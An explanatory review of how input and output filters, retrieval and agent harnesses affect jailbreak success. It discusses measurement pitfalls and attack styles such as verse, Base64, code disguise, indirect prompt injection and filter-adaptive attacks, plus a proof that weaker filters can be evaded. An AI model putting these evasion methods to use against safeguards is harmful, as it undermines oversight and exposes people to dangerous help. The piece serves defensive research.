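# How filters, retrieval and agent software change the success of jailbreaks in deployed AI systems

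## What surrounds a model in use, and how a layer's effect is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it is the core of chatbots, search assistants and coding tools. Developers train most of these models on selected examples to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This is called *refusal training*, or safety alignment in many papers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use persuasion or role-play. Others use unusual phrasing, which keeps the meaning of the request but puts it in a form that is rare in safety training, such as verse, riddles, code, ciphers, shifted tense or a little-used language.

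Researchers have mostly tested jailbreaks on the *raw model*, which is the trained model accessed directly, with its own refusals but no surrounding software. Most people use a *deployed system*, which is the model together with everything that handles text or actions before, during and after its answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that earlier tests may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks because they left out filters. Other layers of a deployed system may raise the success rate.

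### The path of one request

An employee might ask a company assistant how many days of leave she can carry into next year and whether it can book the first Monday off.

Her text first reaches an *input filter*, which checks the user's words before the model answers. This is often a *guard model*, a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a configurable filter called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service evaluates the input against all the customer's policies in parallel. If it detects a violation, it returns a preset message and discards any model output. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also lists masking, which replaces sensitive text with an identifier. Customers choose the action separately for prompts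 and responses.

The leave question passes, but to answer it the model needs the company handbook, which was not in its training data. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) fetches documents related to the query and places them in the model's context, the text that the model receives before it writes. This also lets whoever wrote those documents put text in the model's context. An *indirect prompt injection* is a set of instructions that a third party places in text that the system later reads. An input filter that receives only the employee's message cannot detect an injection in a retrieved document.

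The model then receives the system's standing instructions, the conversation and the handbook passages as one continuous text. At this stage the model itself can refuse, or it can write an answer or request a tool call.

To book the Monday, the model needs a tool, and therefore an *agent harness*, which is the prompts and software that let a model plan, call tools and act over several steps. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compare scientific agents with the models inside them. They note that in many such systems the model's weights stay the same while the instructions, the available information and the sequence of steps change. The *orchestration* is the part that divides the task and passes the pieces between steps, tools or models. In the example, one call looks up the leave balance and another writes to the calendar. The calendar program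 receives a name and a date, not the conversation. The booking is made as soon as the calendar call runs, so a later check on the wording of the reply cannot prevent it.

The *output filter* comes last. It checks the model's answer before or while the system shows it, and can release the answer, mask part of it or replace it. A plain output filter checks the answer alone, whereas an *exchange classifier* checks it together with the conversation that produced it. Either kind covers only the text that the builder routes through it. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter excludes reasoning blocks, the working text that some models write before their answer. AWS notes that customers can also attach the filter to agents and document collections, so coverage depends on how they assemble the system.

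### When a jailbreak of the whole system counts

Xin and colleagues write the filtered system as a formula, with P for the user's prompt and LLM for the model:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The inner filter first checks the prompt P. It returns P unchanged if it finds nothing harmful, and otherwise returns a blank or a fixed reply. The model answers whatever it receives, and the outer filter applies the same rule to that answer. A jailbreak counts as successful only if neither filter flags anything and the final text fulfils the harmful goal. The last condition matters because a heavily disguised prompt may pass both filters but leave the model unable to give a useful answer.

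The formula leaves out the retrieval and tool steps in the middle of the employee's request. With retrieval, the inner part becomes LLM(Filter(P), D), where D is the fetched documents. D does not pass through the inner filter unless the builder adds a check for it. With an agent harness, the model runs several times, and each tool result becomes new input.

### The basic measures

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated number of tries and a stated judge. The judge, which can be a person, a list of keywords or another model, decides whether an answer is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests and not attacks. If one attempt in fifty works on a request, many papers count that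 request as a full success. A *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain.

Evaluating a filter requires two further numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful prompts, or of the answers to them, that the filter flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Neither means much alone. Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics and ran both sets through several filters without any jailbreak. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged every request in both sets, so it had a perfect detection rate but did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

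The *pass rate* is the share of harmful cases that neither filter flags. A high pass rate can be mistaken for a high ASR, but it doesn't measure whether the model complied. One automated attack on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had an ASR of 17% with no filter, while 57% of its cases passed OpenAI's moderation filter. So at least 40% of all cases passed the filter even though the model gave no harmful answer. The paper's pass-rate formula labels a missed harmful prompt "FP", which usually means a harmless prompt that the filter wrongly flags.

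### What repeated tries do

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can bring a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of failing 36 times in a row is 0.95^36, or about 16%. An attacker with 36 tries therefore succeeds at least once about 84% of the time, even though the chance on each try is still 5%.

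A layer's measured effect also depends on the number of tries. Suppose a filter cuts the chance that a try succeeds from 5% to 1%. The ASR falls by 4 points on a single try, but over 36 tries it falls by about 54 points, from 84% to about 30%.

Real requests do not all have the same chance of success. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a study of 19 attacks and 15 defences, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 plain harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 times each, as a baseline without any attack. The average success per try was 4.89%, so the formula predicts that roughly 84 of the 100 requests would succeed at least once. Only 8 did. Those 8 succeeded on about 61% of their tries, and the other 92 never did. In general, putting the average chance into the formula gives a ceiling on the share of requests that succeed at least once. The true share reaches that ceiling only if every request is equally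 vulnerable.

The clustering depends on settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 models 49 times per request while raising the *temperature*, which controls randomness. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success rose, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

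### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

The choice of judge alone can change an attack's measured success rate from very high to very low. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models with harmful requests in four little-used languages. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0%. A judge model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Of 50 final responses selected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody has independently validated the stricter judge in this setting, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either. But a keyword judge is a poor measure of attacks that use unusual phrasing, because they tend to produce odd answers that contain no refusal.

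Better judges err too, and their errors need not cancel out. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and w the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The reported ASR will on average be h × a + w × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail on 50% of requests and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If h is 76% and w is 16% on the first system, its reported ASR is 46%. If h is 90% and w is 30% on the second, its reported ASR is 60%. The judge's errors alone make the second system look 14 points worse.

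The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. A benchmark examined in the same paper has 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, and much of that may be ordinary helpfulness.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. In one paper, the proposed method, which varied the model's settings, had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established attack. But the proposed method was given 392 responses per request, and the established attack was given one. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 tries would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

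Three results for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 show how much these choices can change the reported number. In each case, the researchers repeatedly sent plain requests, with no jailbreak.

| Study | Requests | Tries per request | Temperature | Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Han | 100, from JBB-Behaviors | 80 | 1.0 | HarmBench judge | 9% |
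| Nguyen and colleagues | 50, from AdvBench | 100 | 0.8 | Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 50% |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | the 160 described above | 50 | 2.0 | not the judge of the original benchmark | 83% |

None of these tests used a filter. But if the 9% and the 83% had appeared in separate papers, with a filter only in the first, a reader might have credited the filter with an enormous effect.

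### Blocks, misses or worsens

Suppose a deployed assistant gives harmful answers to 30% of the requests in a test. If the raw model gives harmful answers to 80% of the same requests, the layers around it block most of the attacks. If the raw model's rate is also 30%, the layers don't reduce it. If the raw model's rate is 5%, something in the system has made the attacks more successful. Telling these cases apart requires testing the same model without the layers. A layer's effect is therefore measured as the *change in ASR* (attack success rate): ASR with the layer minus ASR of the same model without it, in percentage points. Lee and colleagues use this difference and, for the same reason, recommend that safety benchmarks keep the base model as a reference.

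Some papers instead report the relative reduction in attack success rate. A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 90% to 45% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the first is a drop of 5 percentage points and the second is a drop of 45.

A filter that only passes or blocks text cannot create a harmful answer that the model would not have given, so in principle it can only stop a jailbreak or miss it. Retrieval and agent harnesses change what the model receives, so they can also make a jailbreak succeed that would otherwise have failed. An average can hide these opposing effects. If a layer stops ten requests that used to succeed and lets another ten succeed that used to fail, the ASR does not change, and only comparing results request by request reveals both effects.

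A small change in ASR may not be an effect of the layer being tested. Luo and Han tested an input filter that rejects improbable strings of words. Against one attack on Vicuna, a small open model, ASR was 91% without the filter and 94% with it. A filter that only rejects prompts is very unlikely to have caused that rise. It more likely came from variation between runs, because the attack uses a model to rewrite the requests, and both the rewrites and the target's answers are random. With 100 requests and an ASR near 90%, the standard error from the choice of requests alone is about 3 points.

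The rule for counting successes can reverse a layer's measured effect. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, the average ASR over three runs was 22.7% with the harness and 26.7% without it, so the harness seemed to help. When a request counted as jailbroken if any of its three runs succeeded, the ASR was 40% with the harness and 36% without it.

Even when the same judge scores answers with and without a layer, part of the measured change may come from differences in the judge's accuracy, because a layer changes the kind of answer it must score. Luo and Han checked their judge against their own labels, and it agreed on 82% of sampled answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones.

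Testing a layer against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles prompts written without that layer in mind. A layer that blocks those prompts may still miss an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker adjusts in response to the particular defence. Luo and Han chose their attacks by success on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at specific defences.

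## Why unusual phrasing weakens a model's own refusals

Without a filter, only the model's refusal training keeps it from answering a harmful request. This training usually works on plainly worded requests but is much less reliable on unusually phrased ones. Later papers often explain the difference with an idea that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023).

### Mismatched generalisation

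During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a vast and varied collection. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. As a result, the model can follow instructions in forms of language that its refusal training never covered, a gap that Wei and colleagues call *mismatched generalisation*. For example, a model that has processed thousands of sonnets can answer a question posed in one, even if its refusal training contained only prose. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem as overfitting, in which refusals fit the limited training examples too closely.

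Wei and colleagues distinguish this weakness from *competing objectives*, where a prompt makes a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Many role-play jailbreaks work this way, and a single prompt can exploit both weaknesses.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested mismatched generalisation with Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. Across 32 harmful requests, with answers labelled by hand, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain versions and 34% of the encoded ones. Claude v1.3, from the developer Anthropic, went from 0% to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3% because it could not reliably read the encoding, and 91% of its answers to the encoded requests were confused or off topic rather than refusals.

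These figures overstate the effect of an encoded request alone, because the researchers also requested an encoded answer. When they encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave 3 harmful answers out of 32, compared with 1 for the plain requests, and Claude gave none. The researchers had no access to either model's training data, so they inferred the mismatch from the models' behaviour.

### The same requests in prose and in verse

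A request rewritten as verse is still in readable language. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers. They took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one in verse. Each target model received both versions once, under its provider's default settings. Three open models judged every answer by majority vote. Five people also labelled 600 of the answers, and the paper reports that their labels agreed strongly with the judges' verdicts.

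| Provider | ASR in prose (%) | ASR in verse (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | +62 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | +57 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | +56 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | +49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | +46 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | +38 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | +23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | +7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | +3 |
| All models | 8.1 | 43.1 | +35 |

The effect of verse was large for seven providers and small for the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave fewer harmful answers to prompts in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%), so the word "universal" in the title is an overstatement. The abstract's claim of success rates "up to 18 times higher" fits only one model, Qwen3-Max, which went from 2.9% to 55.4%. But harmful answers increased in all 12 categories of harm, from 25 percentage points for sexual content to 45 for privacy, which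 a gap in refusal training on one topic could not explain.

Bisconti and colleagues describe this as a test of raw models, but a provider can screen text behind its interface without outsiders knowing. Filters may therefore explain some of the low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can run independently, also had a low rate of 8.9%.

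If models fail because they can read verse but have not learned to refuse harmful requests written in it, more capable models might fail more often. The results are mixed. Within the GPT-5 family, the attack success rate for verse rose with size, from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest. But it fell with size between OpenAI's two open models, from 23% to 9%, and between the two Qwen models, from 69% to 55%.

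The paper also reports an average ASR of 62% for 20 hand-written poems. It gives no ASR for the same 20 requests in prose, so the figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

### How much of the rise comes from verse

Even in the paired test, verse may not account for all 35 points. According to the 2025 paper, the rewriting instruction forbade any strengthening of the harmful content. But *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) prints the instruction for what appears to be the same set of poems, and it pushed the rewriting model towards more pointed requests for harmful help. Some of the prose originals may have received harmless answers simply because their requests were milder.

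The judges also used a low threshold and could count any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer had little practical use. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much the threshold can affect results. In that test of seven small open models, obfuscated requests had an ASR of 62.3%, against 7.7% for direct ones, when partly harmful answers counted as successes. But the judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests as fully harmful.

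Queiroz (2025) raises further objections to the verse study in a critical essay, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*. The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and its poems were unpublished. Language models wrote the 1,200 poems and judged most of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the rewriter, one of the three judges and one of the 25 targets.

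These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of it. The same judges scored the prose and the verse, and the rise was large for models from seven unrelated developers.

### Removing one poetic device at a time

Queiroz also objected that the study treated verse as a single property, without separating metre, rhyme, metaphor and other devices. Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the research group behind the verse study, later tried to separate them. They tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on which attacks from the full set succeeded 10.4% of the time in prose and 46.9% in verse.

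For 30 of the prose and verse pairs, researchers removed poetic devices from the poems and added the same devices to the prose, first one at a time and then in combination. Removing a device should restore the refusals if the jailbreak depends on it, and adding it to prose should prevent refusals if the device is enough to cause the jailbreak.

No poetic device passed either test consistently. Changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases on average. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, while adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. In one example, the model still gave a harmful answer after the researchers removed several metrical devices, and refused only when almost nothing poetic remained. The researchers conclude that the irregularities have a cumulative effect.

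Their results on vocabulary complicate this conclusion. In the 7 cases where adding rhyme seemed to cause a harmful answer, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and they found that rhyme itself was not responsible. When they tested vocabulary directly, putting the explicit terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes, but substituting moderately neutral words did not. Much of the effect of verse may therefore come from the absence of familiar warning words. The researchers attribute the effect to irregular style combined with softer vocabulary.

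The experiment is too small to rank the devices, because a result of 5 in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. The edits also can't fully isolate each device, since changing a rhyme changes words, sounds and often syntax.

The paper also includes a separate 20 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand. On these, Qwen3-14B gave 7 harmful answers to verse and 6 to prose, practically no difference. Twenty pairs are too few to overturn the result from 1,200, but they suggest that the gap depends heavily on the requests and how they are rewritten.

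### Whether the model detects verse but misses the harm

One possible explanation is that the model processes a poem as if it were prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this by examining *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each earlier piece of text as it produces the next one.

The researchers recorded Qwen3-14B's attention while it wrote the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. They summarized it in 72 numbers measuring how much went to features such as punctuation, figurative language and the harmful core of the request, then trained simple classifiers on these numbers. One distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two others, one for prose and one for verse, distinguished harmful answers from safe ones with only about 66% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

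The researchers infer that the model detects the literary form, but that this processing is largely separate from its detection of harmful content. That would fit mismatched generalisation, since the model would have the information it needs to follow the poem without that information triggering a refusal.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good, but the 98.5% figure overstates it. The poems were on average more than three times as long as the prose, and punctuation was the strongest cue. The classifier could have used these surface differences even if the model had no general concept of poetry.

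The evidence for the second part is weaker. A refusal usually appears within the first 50 tokens of an answer, so a person could often tell from those tokens whether the model had refused. If the 72 numbers can't separate the same answers well, they probably leave out much of what determines the outcome. The method keeps only the strongest signal among 40 parallel attention units in each layer and then averages across layers and words. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the relevant computation involves other parts of the network. They also didn't alter the model's attention to see whether refusals returned, so their result is a correlation in one model.

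### Other styles and newer models

The closest follow-ups on other models come from the same group and test other styles rather than repeating the verse experiment. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) asked models to analyse the plots of 40 hand-written science-fiction stories containing harmful content. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 71.3% across 26 models, 25 of them from the verse study. It was 47.5% for Anthropic's models and 50.0% for OpenAI's.

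The story results are weaker evidence about style than the paired verse test. The stories had no prose baseline, and some of the harmful procedure was already in the prompt, so an answer could count as unsafe for restating it. The tables are also inconsistent about whether the 71.3% covers all 40 stories or only the ten most successful.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, did include a baseline. They rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, such as bureaucratic jargon and scholastic theology, and tested 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time, and the rewritten ones 36.8% to 64.7%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models had the lowest success rate on rewritten requests, 16.7%, while OpenAI's had a rate of about 42%. In the verse study, OpenAI's rate was only 8.7%. The two studies tested different sets of models, but the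 difference suggests that resistance to one style may not extend to others. The rewritten prompts also gave the models an analytical task, so competing objectives may explain part of the rise.

Some recent models refuse well under other kinds of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks from the family that worked best against it. The study used hardened configurations and sustained automated attacks, so it can't show whether verse has become less effective. It does show that a newer version is not always safer. Fable 5.1 gave 1,282 confirmed harmful answers and Fable 5 gave 620, even though the researchers used only half as many families of attack against Fable 5.1.

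### What a filter has to recover

A filter in front of these models can fail on the same inputs. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If the model can decode Base64 and the filter can't, the filter will miss a harmful request in that encoding.

A filter has to identify what the user is requesting, whatever form the request takes. The Qwen3-14B results suggest that verse is easy to detect, but a filter that blocked all verse would also block harmless poems, and an attacker could switch to a folktale or bureaucratic prose. A list of forbidden words would miss many of these requests because the rewriting often removes the explicit terms.

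## How input filters read a request

Input filters use different signals to decide whether a request is harmful. Some filters look for particular words. Others estimate how improbable the text is, how closely it resembles known harmful requests, or what the user wants. Wording that gets past one of these checks may not get past another.

### Word lists and perplexity checks

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a listed word or pattern. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes such rules as fast and easy to inspect but weak against attacks that match no known pattern. Requests written in verse often get past them for this reason.

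A longer word list catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured this on hate speech rather than jailbreaks. The test used hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults, and harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. In English, a published list of offensive words flagged 39% of the hateful statements and 53% of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers left very common words in the list, it flagged 54% and 70%. It flagged nothing in Hindi written in Latin letters, because the list had Hindi words only in their native script.

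A *perplexity check* uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i after the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

According to Wang and colleagues, perplexity filters work only against attacks that add unreadable strings of characters. A folktale or a page of bureaucratic prose is fluent, so it should score much like ordinary writing. Consistent with this, Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter left the attack success rate above 90% against an attack that used a model to reword requests. Ciphers and Base64 should score high, but so should harmless text that the scoring model predicts poorly, such as a product key or a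 message in a little-used language.

### Guard models and gradient detectors

A guard model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Meta's PromptGuard is a small classifier that labels each prompt as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further to identify unsafe text and its category of harm. Both respond to learned patterns rather than fixed words, so they can catch harmful requests that a word list would miss. But as with refusal training, their examples can't cover every way of phrasing a request.

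*Gradient detectors* use a language model's internal workings instead of a separate set of labels for wording. GradSafe, the best-known example in these tests, pairs the user's prompt with a compliant reply that begins "Sure". It calculates the gradient, which measures how each of the model's parameters would need to change to make that reply more likely. Plainly harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so GradSafe flags a prompt if its gradients resemble those stored from harmful examples.

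This method needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it with a closed model's gradients. It also depends on the model processing the request as harmful, so a disguise that avoids the processing that normally leads to a refusal may avoid the gradient signal too. That would explain why, in tests by Xin and colleagues, GradSafe flagged 97% of plain harmful requests but none of those disguised as code. They themselves attribute the result to GradSafe's heavy reliance on a meaningful question followed by "Sure".

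### General models as judges

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a request is harmful, without training it as a filter. Wang and colleagues describe SelfDefend, in which a model summarises the user's intention before judging it. Other systems write out a longer chain of reasoning first. The judgement depends on the inferred purpose of the request, so unusual phrasing should matter less if the model can understand it.

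Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in this way. Against the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the prompts. It was also slow and expensive. Checking both the prompt and the answer took 7.2 seconds on average and cost about one US cent, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. (The paper's table gives these times in seconds and its text gives them in milliseconds, but seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.)

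### Rewriting the request

Some defences change a prompt before the model answers it. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and takes a vote over the model's responses. SemanticSmooth and JailGuard make larger changes, such as paraphrasing the prompt or translating it into another language. These methods work when an attack depends on the exact text of the prompt.

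Small random changes to a prompt should disrupt an attack that needs a precise string of characters, but a request written as a poem keeps its form after a few misspellings. Paraphrasing has a better chance against verse, since it could turn the request back into the plain prose that refusal training covers. But paraphrasing requires a model that can interpret the request, so it would fail on a cipher that the model can't decode.

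Unlike a filter that only passes or blocks requests, one that rewrites them can also make the model's answer more harmful. In *SoK*, a separate survey with the same short title, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on 11 models and compared results request by request. They found cases where a defence turned a previously safe answer into a harmful one. They also found that a low ASR sometimes meant that the model had failed to carry out a disguised request, rather than refused it. Together, these findings suggest that rewriting could backfire by turning a garbled request that the model couldn't follow into a clear one that it can.

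### A request disguised as code

Xin and colleagues released the main comparison of filters in December 2025 and published the final version in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They applied ten published attacks to their 417 harmful requests and tested them on five small open models and on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, though they did not try every attack on every model. The six filters were OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, GradSafe, o3 and InjecGuard, a classifier designed to reduce PromptGuard's false alarms. They did not test word lists, perplexity checks or rewriting.

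One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, presents a harmful request as a code-completion task. Without filtering, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 71% of these disguised requests. The table shows the percentage of plain requests, disguised requests and GPT-4o's answers that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Plain harmless requests flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | Disguised requests flagged | Answers flagged | Neither request nor answer flagged |
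|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 5 | 77 | 10 | 59 | 41 |
| Llama Guard | 6 | 96 | 39 | 85 | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| InjecGuard | 6 | 47 | 100 | 51 | 0 |
| GradSafe | 12 | 97 | 0 | not applicable | 100 |
| o3 | 14 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 2 |

The disguise cut detection by OpenAI's API from 77% to 10% and by Llama Guard from 96% to 39%, but it hardly affected o3. The filters and underlying requests were the same in both columns, so the change in form probably caused the drop.

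OpenAI's API and Llama Guard did much better on the answers than on the requests, because GPT-4o had already decoded the request and the filters no longer had to. For OpenAI's API, checking the request as well added practically nothing. It flagged 59% of the answers, and it flagged either the request or the answer in the same 59% of cases. For o3, checking the request alone was almost enough.

The figures also give limits on how much an input filter could lower ASR. OpenAI's API flagged only 10% of the disguised requests. Even if all of those would have succeeded, blocking them would lower ASR only from 71% to 61%. With Llama Guard as the input filter, ASR would be between 32% and 61%. With o3, it would be at most 3%, a drop of at least 68 points.

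InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain harmful requests but flagged every disguised one, so it was probably reacting to the code format rather than the harm. That would still stop this attack, but it might also block a programmer's harmless request in a similar format. Xin and colleagues measured false positives for every filter in the table only on plain harmless requests, so InjecGuard's 6% false positive rate would not reveal this problem.

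### Whether filters are winning

Xin and colleagues conclude from results like these that filters are currently "winning" against jailbreaks. Their main evidence is that pass rates are usually well below the attack success rates reported for models without filters.

A pass rate also counts unflagged attempts that failed anyway, so it can't be read as an attack success rate (ASR). But when the pass rate is lower than the original ASR, the filter must have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded, because a jailbreak has to pass the filter to succeed. Comparing the two rates therefore understates how much the filter helps.

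A breakdown of the attacks on Mistral-7B, a small open model, provides better evidence by separating successful attempts from failed ones. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and places it inside another task, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 85% without a filter. For the same prompts, checking only the input with OpenAI's API would reduce this to 53%, and Llama Guard would reduce it to 10%. For TAP, an automated attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, ASR would fall from 98% to 28% with the API and 12% with Llama Guard.

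An earlier survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), cited a study in which external filters reduced the average success of jailbreaks only slightly. The difference may come from better filters, different attacks or different ways of counting success.

The claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack is much weaker than it sounds. PromptGuard's near-perfect detection doesn't support it, because PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request. An operator also has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will arrive, and GradSafe, a reasonable choice for plain requests, would have been useless against the code disguise. Without PromptGuard, the evidence for broad protection comes mainly from o3, which is the most expensive filter to run and has the second-highest false positive rate.

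Some entries in the paper's tables also can't be correct. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts sent to GPT-4o by PAIR, another automated attack, so at most 1% could have passed, but the table gives a pass rate of 29%. The figures for the code disguise on GPT-4o are consistent with one another, but small differences elsewhere in the tables aren't strong evidence.

A more serious limitation is that attackers in the main experiment used prompts designed to defeat the model alone and did not adapt them to the filters. The final paper includes a small test in which TAP could use the verdict of OpenAI's moderation filter as feedback while attacking Mistral-7B. With the filter in place, the ordinary version of TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version succeeded 88.3% of the time. Without the filter the rate was 97.6%, so adapting the attack reduced the filter's benefit from 69 percentage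 points to 9.

Xin and colleagues emphasise that the adapted attack needed more attempts, but the average rose only from 2.0 to 3.4 rounds. The test covered one attack, one target and one of the weaker filters, so the result can't be extended to o3. It does mean the main results describe protection against people who reuse known jailbreaks, and are much weaker evidence of protection against a persistent attacker who can observe what the filter blocks.

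### The cost of false positives

Most chatbot requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter with Llama Guard's measured rates would catch 96 of them and block about 6,000 harmless requests.

Real traffic should produce fewer errors than this, because Xin and colleagues matched their harmless requests to harmful topics. Few people ask for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology or a poem about the Holocaust, two requests that filters wrongly flagged in the study. But even with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the filter would block about 500 harmless requests to catch those 96.

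Xin and colleagues attribute many of these errors to sensitive words in harmless contexts, such as "bomb" in a question about history. Physical harm was the most common topic among the false positives, followed by privacy and sexual content. Guard models do more than match words, but they still seem to rely on individual words.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false positives and missed harm often have the same cause, which is that the filter treats certain words as evidence of harm. Such a filter blocks people who use those words innocently and misses people who express the same harm differently. Changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. Their tests support this for word lists and for an older toxicity classifier, which ranked hateful statements above harmless ones at a rate close to chance. Newer guard models did better, but their developers built them to judge requests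 to a chatbot under a broad safety policy rather than to moderate hate speech.

### What a weaker filter cannot recognise

Operators have a reason to use a filter that is smaller and faster than the main model, because the filter has to run on every request. The main model can then decode disguises that the filter can't, a gap that Wei and colleagues warned about. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can close this gap.

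Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a long and predictable amount of computation to solve. One version depends on the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes, r is a number smaller than n, and t is the number of times that the solver must square r. Whoever created the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Mathematicians know of no such shortcut for anyone else, who must do the squarings one after another, and adding more computers doesn't help.

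In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The encrypted text looks random, so it can replace the random choices a program makes when it writes an innocent prompt. A specially constructed model can recover the encrypted text from the resulting prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

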